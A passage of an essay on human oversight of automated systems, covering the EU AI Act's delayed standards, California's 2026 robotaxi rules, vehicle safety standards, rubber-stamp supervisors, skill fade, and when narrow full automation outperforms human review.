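A company can therefore avoid the duty by selling a system to private customers before the deadline and then not changing its design. The regulation also removed machinery from the products that the Act covers directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

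One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard, on quality management. Companies still have no official account of what effective oversight looks like. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the abilities that overseers should have under Article 14, some of which are much easier to check than others. For example, an inspector can see whether a stop button exists, but finding out whether a tired person would press it in time takes an experiment.

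California's rules are narrower and already in force. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Besides the emergency line and the two-minute clearance order, they require companies to annually update their plans for dealing with first responders and to provide access to a manual override, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. They also set standards for remote staff. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 for the most serious, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

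The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions, CDLLife reports. Its November ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips showed that it was willing to impose strict limits. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a further rule that penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, which is a long delay in a house fire.

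Vehicle safety standards started from a narrower idea of what can go wrong. Koopman and Widen compare three. ISO 26262 covers injuries from malfunctions, so it implicitly treats a car that works as designed as safe, even if that design makes it freeze in front of a fire engine. It also takes account of how controllable a hazard is, a criterion that fits poorly when nobody is there to control the car. ISO 21448 adds hazards from incomplete specifications and the limits of sensors, but still mostly concerns crashes. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, also counts property damage and other losses. It calls for a structured argument from the company that the whole system is acceptably safe, but lets the company decide what that argument has to show.

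### The supervisor who takes the blame

A legal duty of oversight can protect the company more than the public. One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Suppose a clerk has to approve 600 automated decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a decision turns out to be wrong, the company can point to the clerk's signature, although nobody could have checked all 600 properly.

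A company can fairly easily test whether a supervisor is really supervising by slipping known errors into the work, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches one in seven, the company knows the safeguard is weak and shouldn't be able to blame the supervisor when it fails.

Police in California can now cite a driverless car company for a moving violation by one of its cars, according to the California DMV. Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some validity in the argument that merely counting the citations might motivate it.

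Fading skill is a harder problem, and it gets worse as machines improve. If a driverless taxi needs help on one trip in 10,000 and a supervisor looks after 20 trips a day, the supervisor handles a real problem about once every 500 working days, or every two years, which is too rarely to stay good at it. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend heavy spending on simulators and exercises, and one exercise a week would give that supervisor about 100 rehearsals for each real event. Supervisors could also do some routine work themselves to stay in practice, but performance would suffer on the days when the machine would have done better.

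### Full automation within a narrow domain

There is a rival answer, which is to restrict the machine to a job so narrow that it never needs human judgement, and then leave it alone. It deserves to be taken seriously, because a human check can do harm. Say the machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones but spoils a share s of the right ones. If all mistakes cost the same, review helps only when

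e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the machine is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, the reviewer can wrongly change up to 12.5% of its correct decisions and still be useful. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer's limit is about 0.5%, and few people are careful enough to stay within it.

Some jobs are good candidates for automation without human intervention. Stopping an electrical failure from spreading through a grid is one, because people couldn't react in time. A robot in a fenced warehouse aisle can also work this way, since no police officer will need to redirect it.

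I think the most important question is whether the machine can detect when it is in a situation it wasn't built for. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is like this, and the machine gets half of them wrong but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Those rare situations would then account for a third of its mistakes. A fence keeps them out of a warehouse, but nothing keeps them off a public road, where a police officer can step out at any junction. The power grid falls somewhere between. A machine can balance the load from one millisecond to the next, but when there isn't enough electricity, a person has to decide whether the hospital or the water pumps lose power first.
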